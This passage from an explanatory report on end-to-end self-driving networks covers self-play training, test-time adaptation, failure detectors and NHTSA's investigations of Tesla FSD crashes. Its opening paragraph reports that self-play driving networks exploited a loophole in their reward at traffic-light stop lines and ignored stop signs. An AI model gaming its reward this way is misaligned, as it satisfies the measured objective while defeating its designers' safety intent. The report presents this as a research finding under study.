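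*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes self-play networks trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy one. The networks did worse than Gigaflow's on two outside benchmarks. They exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other cars to make way. In the team's own tests, however, they almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. Ignoring stop signs makes sense for a network whose reward barely depends on stopping at them, whereas a network trained to imitate human drivers would have copied the stops without needing a reward for them.

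These self-play networks receive the positions of objects, like a privileged planner, so the training prepares them for unusual traffic and their own errors but not for unfamiliar images. *SHRED* describes TerraTransfer, an attempt to address this limitation by aligning a self-play network with a pretrained vision model to get an end-to-end driver without human demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning directly from images has a weaker record. In the CARLA tests, networks trained this way completed few trips in unfamiliar towns, whereas CaRL, which learned from true positions, performed best of the planners that Canevaro and colleagues tested in new cities. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that trial and error improves planning more readily than perception. Training in scenes reconstructed from real video would make the images more realistic, but a network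 learning by trial and error soon leaves the recorded path, where the reconstruction is worst.

### Adapting while driving

All these methods finish before the car leaves the factory. Test-time adaptation continues to change the network during the drive, without human labels. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, developed a version called P²-TTA, which combines two signals that a car can compute for itself:

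$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-q_i\log q_i-(1-q_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert^2 .$$

The first part measures uncertainty in perception. Each $q_i$ is the network's confidence in one of its detections, and the term in brackets is 0.69 when the confidence is 50% but only 0.06 when it is 99%. Fog tends to move confidences towards 50%, and minimising this part moves them back towards 0% or 100%. However, this can also make the network more confident in wrong detections.

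The second part compares the last plan with what happened. $\hat p_t$ is the current position the network would have predicted for the car from the previous image, $p_t$ is the car's actual position, and $\lambda$, normally 1, sets the weight of the comparison. In tests on UniAD, adaptation recovered more of the lost performance with both parts than with either part alone. With the second part alone, the paths came closer to the human's, but collisions increased.

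P²-TTA changes only the numbers that rescale signals inside certain layers. In UniAD, these are 30,208 of 132 million parameters, or 0.02%. (The paper's average of 0.11% across six networks should read 0.11 per thousand.) After each change, the method clips the new values to a narrow band around their recent average. It then recalculates the last plan and undoes the change if the plan has not moved closer to the car's actual position. This takes about 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre chip.

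When Fang and colleagues added strong random noise to nuScenes images, UniAD's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres. Adaptation reduced it to 1.25 metres, undoing 29.5% of the increase. The average recovery over six networks was 36.4%, but it falls to about 25% without one network whose error had risen by only two centimetres and then dropped nearly all the way back. In another test, a planner trained only in Boston drove through recordings of three districts of Singapore. Adaptation reduced its path error in all three, including from 1.06 to 0.90 metres in One-North, but the error stayed well above the 0.61 metres it had achieved in Boston.

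These recordings flatter the second signal, because a human was driving. "Where the car is now" means where the human took it, so the network receives a steady supply of fresh human demonstrations. When the network itself drives, the car goes roughly where the plan sent it, and a bad plan can agree perfectly with the result. Closed-loop tests are therefore more telling. Fang and colleagues ran one on ten Bench2Drive routes with the same strong noise:

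| Network | Driving score: clean images | With noise | With noise and adaptation | Routes completed without fault (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 7, 4, 6 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 4, 2, 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 6, 1, 1 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 3, 3, 3 |
| TCP | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 2, 2, 3 |

The driving score rose for every network, but usually by less than half of what the network had lost. The true gains are probably smaller, because there were only ten routes and, where the team had tried several settings, it reported the one with the highest score after adaptation.

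Adaptation tended to reduce larger initial errors more, but it also increased the path error in some scenes. In one example, the adapted path overshot to the other side of the human's path. With GPS errors of around four metres and heading errors of around ten degrees, adaptation no longer improved the path, because the car was comparing its plan with a wrong position.

*EvoPSF* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) updates a driving network using its errors in predicting where other road users will go. An update starts only when the planner spreads its probability over many candidate paths, so the method does not correct a planner that is confident but wrong. The method selects the few road users to which the planner gives the most attention, and compares their predicted positions with where the network detects them in the next frame. Other road users choose their own paths, so this signal depends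 less on the car's own plan. Jin and colleagues report better planning in transfers between Boston and Singapore and in altered weather.

Adaptation suits shifts that last, such as fog, a dirty lens or a new city, because the car has time to collect feedback before the condition ends. It doesn't help with a sudden hazard, such as a mattress falling off the car in front, because the network has to respond correctly before it gets any feedback.

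Adaptation also complicates approval. Developers and regulators test a network with fixed parameters, but the networks in adapting cars gradually become different from the one that passed and from each other. After a crash, investigators would need a record of the parameters at that moment to reproduce what the network did. The safeguards in P²-TTA limit each step but not the total change, because the average around which the method clips also moves. With the published settings, a parameter could drift by 0.001 per update if every change went the same way, or by 1.0 after a thousand updates. That is a large change for a scaling factor, which typically starts near 1. The nuScenes experiments reset the parameters to their original values after each scene of about 20 seconds, so they did not test what would happen over an hour's drive. A developer could build the same reset into a car, but the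 car would then have to adapt to the fog again after each reset.

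## Experiments in detecting unfamiliar scenes

No training method prepares a network for every scene, so researchers have also built detectors that raise an alarm when the network is likely to fail. The car could then slow down or signal for help. A useful detector must work on scenes that nobody collected in advance and rarely raise an alarm on ordinary ones.

### A network's own confidence

Some networks, such as PilotNet, output a steering value and no measure of confidence. Networks that score candidate paths usually give each path a probability, using a softmax function to turn the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose that in a strange scene the better of two candidates has a raw score of −50 and the other −55. Both scores may be far lower than any in training, but the softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the better candidate gets a probability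 of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%.

Networks learn their confidence from the same recordings they learn to drive from, so training doesn't teach them to have low confidence in scenes that the recordings lack. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) cites earlier work that found softmax probabilities unreliable in networks as complex as those used for driving.

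### Unusual scenes and bad plans

A detector can be designed to identify unusual scenes or scenes in which the car will drive badly. These are often different scenes. For example, a car doesn't need to react to a hot-air balloon above a field, even though the sight is unusual, while a left turn across traffic is common but difficult.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well each kind of detector predicts bad plans by VAD on nuScenes recordings. A plan counted as bad if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it hit something that the human driver's path avoided. 31% of the plans were bad. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

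| What the detector used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 |
| The car's motion and route command | 0.753 |
| VAD's internal planning features | 0.844 |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path | 0.900 |
| All of the last two rows' inputs | 0.890 |

The first two detectors measured only how far the features were from those in the training data, and they performed barely better than guessing. The others were small networks trained on examples of good and bad plans. Giving a detector VAD's internal features did not improve it if it already had the car's motion and the planned path.

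Novelty might matter more when driving scenes differ substantially from the training data. The nuScenes training and test recordings come from the same two cities, so few test scenes were very unfamiliar. In a separate test on a network that draws lane maps, novelty predicted large errors fairly well (AUROC 0.729).

The 0.900 is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector can score well on heading errors just by recognising turns. VAD's plans often head in a different direction from the human's in turns but rarely do on straight roads. The route command alone scored 0.795 on these errors. Among sharply curved paths, every detector performed close to chance. When a bad plan was defined as one that came within a metre of another road user, the best AUROC was only about 0.70.

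### Planning with several models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar scenes. They trained an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design but different starting weights, each on a different random sample of the recordings. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer in familiar scenes, but their answers tend to differ in unfamiliar ones because they depend more on each network's starting weights and sample.

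Each model $k$ gives a likelihood $q_k(y\mid x)$ that an expert would take path $y$ in scene $x$. The method, robust imitative planning, chooses

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big],$$

where $p(G\mid y)$ is high for paths that end near the goal $G$. The minimum means that each path gets the score of its most pessimistic model. A milder version replaces the minimum with the average. The measure of disagreement is the variance of the scores across the models,

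$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

As a made-up example, suppose three models score two paths that lead equally well to the goal:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −3.7 | 14.2 |
| Gentle right | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 | 0.2 |

With model 1 or 2 alone, the car would go straight on. Taking either the minimum or the average of the models' scores selects the gentle right, which no model scores very low.

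For a closed-loop test, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA routes with features that do not appear in the one town in the training data. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| Learning by cheating, camera | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Learning by cheating, true positions | 3 | 5 | 0 |
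| Single likelihood model | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic model | 69 | 75 | 6 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic model | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The optimistic ensemble had as many models as the other two but did no better overall than a single model. The other two ensembles therefore improved on the single model because of how they combined the scores. The planner given true positions from the simulator did very badly, so better perception alone would not have solved these routes. With standard errors of up to 14 points in the ensemble results, it is uncertain whether the average or the pessimistic version did better. Even the best planner failed on most roundabouts.

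Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood was not.

In an adaptive version, the car requests a path from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows that path, and the system adds it to the training data and updates the models. Success on the hardest routes rose with the number of requests. However, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which is always available and responds immediately. The updates can also erase what the models learned earlier.

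An ensemble can't detect a gap in the training data that leads all its models to the same wrong output. For example, if every obstacle in the training recordings left room to pass, all the models may give the same command to drive into a blocked road.

### Image reconstruction error

Stocco and Calzana's detector, SelfOracle, looks only at the camera images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and heavy rain badly. For an image $x$ with $N$ pixel values and its reconstruction $x'$, the error is

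$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. It then sets the alarm threshold so that those errors exceed it at a chosen rate. In the published example, the average error is about 0.038, and a 1% rate gives a threshold of about 0.065.

The researchers trained PilotNet and two entries from Udacity's steering competition to drive on three simulated tracks in normal conditions. They then ran 72 simulations, most of them with darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded. A prediction counted only if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for their variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to the code:

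| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

With the 5% setting, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions came before a failure. The predictions were nearly as good six seconds ahead, which Stocco and Calzana partly attribute to the weather in their tests worsening gradually. A sudden hazard, such as a deer running into the road, would not give that kind of warning.

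The formula also makes small objects hard to detect, because it averages over the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mattress that covers 1% of the image can raise the error by at most 0.01. The error for an average image would then rise from 0.038 to at most 0.048, still well below the threshold.

According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it has no information about the driving network's inner workings. It gives an image the same score whether the network drives well or badly in rain.

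### Predicting the failures of current networks

Newer detectors mostly learn to predict failure directly. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should be judged by the failures it catches, because unusual inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. Their RiskMonitor is a small network attached to an already trained planner. Its inputs are the planner's internal features for the car and for each other road user, and the distances between those users' predicted paths and the car's plan. It learns from recordings in which the plan would have brought the car within a metre of another road user.

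On nuScenes, RiskMonitor reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 with four planners, including UniAD and VAD. An ensemble whose members voted on whether the plan would overlap another road user's predicted path reached 0.82 with UniAD and 0.70 with VAD. Xiong and colleagues found that errors in the predicted paths make such overlap checks unreliable for most plans. Another common method, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the planned path varies, reached 0.64 with UniAD. This method measures general uncertainty about the path, which does not necessarily mean the path is dangerous.

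The team then made the car brake to a standstill at each alarm in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders dangerous situations from real recordings. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. Half of all moments in this test led to a collision, so braking was usually right. The hazards were stationary, head-on or from the side, and the result does not show how often a following vehicle would have hit the braking car.

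Many vision-language-action models output a written explanation of their plan, which offers another signal. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked whether the planned path matches the explanation. They collected 150 explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because they mentioned something that was not in the scene. Of the remaining 100 paths, 26 did not match their explanation. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

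Their best monitor gives a large language model the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map. The team compared it with SelfOracle, which they retrained on about 126,000 images, and with a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is no more than two seconds away. They also tested all the monitors on 15 unsafe plans picked from hazardous scenes.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe plans | Hazardous scenes flagged, of 15 |
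|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation against path | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |

SelfOracle's poor result fits the finding that novelty and bad planning are different, although the comparison included only nine unsafe plans. It also favours the new monitor, because people had already removed the 50 cases with unreliable explanations, including eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. A car would have to handle those cases too, and a planned path can match a false explanation perfectly.

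For vision-language-action models that control robot arms, the most promising detectors use the model's internal activity. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports that such monitors did best overall at telling failed attempts from successful ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor that detected up to 30% more failures early than the best earlier learned method, at the same false-alarm rate. The monitor also predicts the type of failure, which would help a car choose a response. The VAD results give reason for caution about using such probes in cars, because a simple detector that used only the car's motion and plan did at least as well in those tests.

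### Choosing training scenes and weighting damaged sensors

An uncertainty estimate can be useful without triggering an alarm. RoCA, the training module that Yasarla and colleagues built for moving planners between cities, uses one to decide which new recordings people should label. For a scene $x$ and a group of stored scenes $B$, its Gaussian process gives the variance

$$\sigma^2=\kappa(x,x)-\kappa(x,B)\,\kappa(B,B)^{-1}\kappa(B,x)+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

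The middle term is large when the new scene resembles stored ones and close to zero when it resembles none, so unfamiliar scenes have the highest variance. Yasarla and colleagues report that choosing scenes to label by their variance worked better than choosing them at random or by an ensemble's uncertainty. False alarms matter much less when choosing scenes to label, because a wrong choice only wastes some labelling time.

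Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, use uncertainty to decide how much of each sensor's data to trust. If mud covers one corner of the camera image, their network reduces the weight of that corner and keeps using the rest. (Tesla's cars also try to detect degraded camera images.)

The network learns to do this from artificial damage. A program adds one of 13 faults, such as glare or a blocked wedge of the lidar scan, and records the damage $M$ to each part of the input, from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed. The network predicts an uncertainty $V$ for each part, and training pushes it towards

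$$\log V_{\text{damaged}}=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M.$$

With $\alpha=3$, the setting for most outputs, a destroyed area should have $e^3\approx20$ times its normal uncertainty. The network then multiplies the features from each area by $\exp(-\eta V)$, where $\eta$ is a learned positive number, so uncertain areas count for less. A separate weight adjusts how much the network relies on the camera as a whole relative to the lidar.

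On long CARLA routes with a fault present throughout, the method had a higher driving score than TransFuser:

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Variance-guided fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The test faults were of the same 13 types as those in training, though the routes were new and some faults were more severe, so the scores provide little evidence about types of damage that were not simulated. The uncertainty barely changed when the camera's colours shifted. When a sensor failed completely, the network could no longer distinguish reliable areas from unreliable ones, and Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate check of the sensor's health. An unfamiliar object that is clearly visible is a different problem, because the sensor data are not damaged.

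### Why a low false-alarm rate can still be too high

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one false alarm in ten hours, it could wrongly flag no more than one frame in 360,000.

Dangerous moments are also much rarer on the road than in most tests. On nuScenes, RiskMonitor caught half of UniAD's collisions, and 63% of its alarms were correct. About 8% of UniAD's plans led to a collision, which works out to false alarms on about 2.6% of safe frames. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, if one frame in 10,000 were dangerous, RiskMonitor would raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one. In NeuroNCAP, where half of the moments were dangerous, 95% of RiskMonitor's alarms were correct.

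Combining frames can reduce false alarms, but it helps less when errors persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the car reacts only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be $0.01^3$, or one in a million, which is about one false alarm every 28 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, so low sun that causes a false flag in one frame will probably cause one in each of the next 29. If the 360 false flags an hour come in runs of 30, they still cause 12 alarms an hour under the three-frame rule.

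SelfOracle averages its error over several frames for this reason. Its false alarm rate in normal conditions is 4.6% of windows lasting about three seconds each. An hour contains 1,200 of these windows, so this rate produces about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter setting produces two or three an hour, but it predicts 56% of failures instead of 77%.

Waiting for more frames also delays the reaction. Two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels six metres. Averaging over a full second can weaken the signal from a hazard that was visible for only half of it. Combining frames therefore works best for lasting conditions such as fog, where it removes brief errors and a one-second delay matters little.

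### What the car can do after an alarm

A false alarm does little harm if the car only slows slightly, but it is dangerous if the car stops on a motorway. The right response depends on how much time is left, what surrounds the car and whether anyone can help.

| Response | Most useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fog or a confusing layout makes the road ahead uncertain | Fast traffic is close behind, or the car is merging |
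| Stop | Something blocks the whole road | The car is in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in a fire engine's way |
| Call a remote operator | The car has stopped safely and needs a decision | The hazard is seconds away, or the connection fails |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is watching and has several seconds | The driver is distracted, or the car is in the middle of a manoeuvre |

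Slowing down is usually the safest first response to an unfamiliar scene, even before the system has identified the problem, because slowing early leaves more options. A car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in five seconds and 75 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, but needs 15 seconds and 225 metres if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the hard stop takes only 33 metres.

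A remote operator who needs ten seconds to understand the scene can't prevent a collision four seconds away, but can tell a stationary car whether to follow a police officer's hand signals. A driver in the car can act faster but must first work out what the car was doing and why it handed over control. At 30 metres per second, a four-second warning gives the driver 120 metres to do this and complete the manoeuvre. If the system has already handed over unnecessarily several times in the past hour, the driver may also be slower to take the next alarm seriously.

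Some systems hand control to a simpler program instead of a person. *Argus* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an end-to-end system's plans for hazards and switches to a basic controller within one frame. The paper proves that the controller won't run into the vehicle ahead or stall. It also proves that the monitor detects every hazard on its list, but that proof assumes accurate perception, which is often what fails in an unfamiliar scene.

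The car also needs a safe option to fall back on. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in a simple motorway simulator that a command can be safe for the car at that moment but make its destination impossible to reach. Rejecting such commands early helped only when combined with a good alternative. The safety rules in *AutoAgent0* likewise raised the success rate only once the car also had better detection and recovery manoeuvres.

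## Investigations of crashes and failures on public roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's software recognises when the cameras can't see well enough and warns the driver. Tesla's cars have had this software since 2021. NHTSA is separately investigating Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD switched on. Both investigations concern supervised FSD, so a human was responsible for the car throughout.

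### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. After Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, the agency opened an investigation in October 2024, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covering about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

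The alleged defect changed from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, in the 2024 stage, to a failure to detect that the system's view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time, in the current one. Tesla introduced this detection software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 30 metres per second, a warning one second before impact leaves 30 metres, and many drivers would travel further than that before braking. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

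Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This result is weak because an alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and the developers may already have studied some of these crashes when they designed the update. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

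There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered questions, many with long lists of parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks about both in the terms a machine learning engineer would use. Some of the answers could settle points that the crash reports leave open:

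| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could establish |
|---|---|
| Number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust | Whether these conditions were out-of-distribution for the detector |
| Correct detections, misses, false alarms and alarm thresholds | How many misses Tesla accepted to avoid false alarms |
| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much information the cameras lose |
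| Time between the last visibility alert and the crash | Whether the driver could have reacted |
| FSD version and detector version in each crash | Which generation of software failed |

NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections. A detector that brakes for every patch of haze would annoy drivers, and the easiest remedy is to raise its threshold. The request is not evidence that Tesla did this. NHTSA asks separately about a change Tesla did make in 2024, when it turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road could more easily miss the new version.

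The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One is that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is that the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Driving that much, around 200 million miles a day, doesn't guarantee that FSD can react safely to every rare scenario. In Koopman's pessimistic example, more than a third of the kinds of surprise would still not have appeared after 100 billion miles, or about 16 months of driving for this fleet. Tesla would also have to find the kinds that did appear in its recordings and train on them successfully.

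Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. On 6 August, NHTSA postponed the deadline for eight of the answers, including the details of each crash, to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case was then still open, and NHTSA had not sought a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

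### Cameras, radar and photon counting

Musk has long argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough network should be enough, and that a second sensor creates a new problem when it disagrees with the first. Electrek reports that Tesla's own engineers advised against removing radar because weather can impair cameras. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing another Electrek report, Musk later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar plus cameras would work better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

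The documents that Tesla gave NHTSA in the first stage included one titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the emails, test records and data behind it. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Radar would help in some of these conditions because its waves pass through fog and dust and sun glare does not affect it, but it would not necessarily have prevented every crash. Low-resolution radar, like the type Tesla removed, does not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or a roadside sign, so driving software often ignores stationary echoes at high speed.

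Tesla says it handles glare with a method it calls direct photon counting. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. According to Musk, the network uses the camera sensor's raw readings instead of the processed picture. Ordinary processing compresses very bright and very dark areas, so raw readings can preserve detail near the sun that the picture would lose. But they can't restore light that never reached the sensor, as in thick fog, or detail in pixels that have already reached their maximum value. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and for an assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash.

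Cameras can also lose their view in good weather. Electrek reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the software sometimes fails to detect it. Tesla has said it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

### Missing information and unfamiliar information

A driving network can fail because the image lacks the information it needs, or because the network has not learned to use information that is there. If low sun whites out the part of the image where a stopped car would appear, the image is the same with or without the car, and no amount of training can teach the network to tell the difference. It can only slow down because part of its view is blocked. An overturned trailer at noon is clearly visible in every camera, so a cleaner lens would not help, but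 better training might.

FSD probably lost or never detected these vehicles because information was missing from the camera images. The network had probably learned what a car ahead looks like, since it is one of the most common objects in any recording of traffic. But the glare may have left a faint outline that a network trained on more such images would have recognised, in which case the crash was partly due to a shift in appearance.

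The detector's failure is harder to explain by missing information, because an image washed out by the sun shows plenty of signs of glare even if the car ahead is not visible. Either the detector had not learned to recognise that kind of glare, or its threshold was too high. Airborne dust is a less clear case, because thin dust over a distant road can look much like pale sky.

The fatal crash involved both kinds of difficulty. It happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. (NHTSA gives the date as the 28th, which it was in universal time.) According to the police account in CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota had stopped to help, and two people had got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of those people,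 a 71-year-old woman, who died. The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

Low sun made the scene harder to see, and driving recordings rarely include people on foot directing traffic on a motorway. Futurism describes a video of the crash in which the car heads fast into the sunset and veers left as a man waves it down, so the software or the driver had probably detected him in time to react a little. The video can't show whether FSD would have stopped for the same people at midday, or for an ordinary queue of cars in the same glare. Engineers could test both by altering the recording and running the software on it again. Tesla has the recordings and the software, but it settled the lawsuit over the crash, so no trial will make such a test public.

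### Which software was driving

Tesla's FSD did not use an end-to-end driving network until version 12, which reached customers widely in March 2024. Version 11 used neural networks to detect objects and lanes, but hand-written code did much of the planning. Version 12 replaced that code with a network on city streets, but Tesla kept using the older software on motorways until late 2024.

| Crash | What happened | Likely software |
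|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Rimrock, Arizona | Model Y hit a stopped vehicle and a pedestrian | Version 11, before end-to-end driving |
| January 2024, Nipton, California | Model 3 collided with another car | Version 11, before end-to-end driving |
| March 2024, Red Mills, Virginia | Model 3 collided with another car | Uncertain, since version 12 was arriving that month |

The months and places come from Notebookcheck, but the software column is inferred from Tesla's release dates. Ars Technica's *Tesla’s “Full Self-Driving” sees pedestrian, chooses not to slow down* (2023) describes version 11.4 as already reaching cars in spring 2023. NHTSA has not published the software version for any of the nine crashes.

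The fatal crash is therefore evidence about cameras and the networks that interpret their images, but it provides very little evidence about end-to-end planning. It is still relevant to newer versions because they also depend on cameras alone and get no more information from a blinded camera than earlier versions did.

The six incidents that NHTSA added in March 2026 may be more relevant to end-to-end driving. Their report numbers run from 11937 to 13788, all above 11579, the highest in the traffic-violation case that the agency opened in October 2025. If NHTSA assigns the numbers roughly in order, Tesla reported all six after that case opened, when its current software was end-to-end on all roads. Some of the cars could still have been running older versions.

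### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The second case concerns traffic violations rather than poor visibility. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covered about 2.9 million cars when it opened on 7 October 2025. By then the agency had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. By 3 December it had 62 complaints from owners, 14 crash reports from the company and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Several of these 80 reports can describe the same event. Some of the increase may have come from owners who complained after hearing about the investigation.

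Most of the reports involve red lights or oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. Eighteen complaints describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. A smaller group of reports describes cars that went straight from a turning lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

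One Florida owner's complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, describes a two-hour trip on which FSD performed well 98% of the way. The car then waited at the front of its lane at a red light for about 45 seconds and suddenly accelerated through the junction, where there was no cross traffic. The complaint is one of the 44 listed in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025).

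One possible explanation is causal confusion, though this is a guess without the car's logs. In CARLA, the BevAD network sometimes drove off at a red light once pedestrians had crossed, and a production network could similarly react to a green arrow for the next lane or to a neighbouring car that starts to move. An unfamiliar scene is a less obvious explanation because cars routinely wait at red lights. So is a blinded camera, because the car had stopped correctly for the light.

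Several Teslas failed at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem was repeatable. Something about the place probably contributed, such as an unusual arrangement of signals or an error in the map data. If the network mishandled the signal arrangement, it could fail at similar junctions elsewhere, whereas a map error might affect only this one. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at Joppa, but NHTSA does not say what the company changed.

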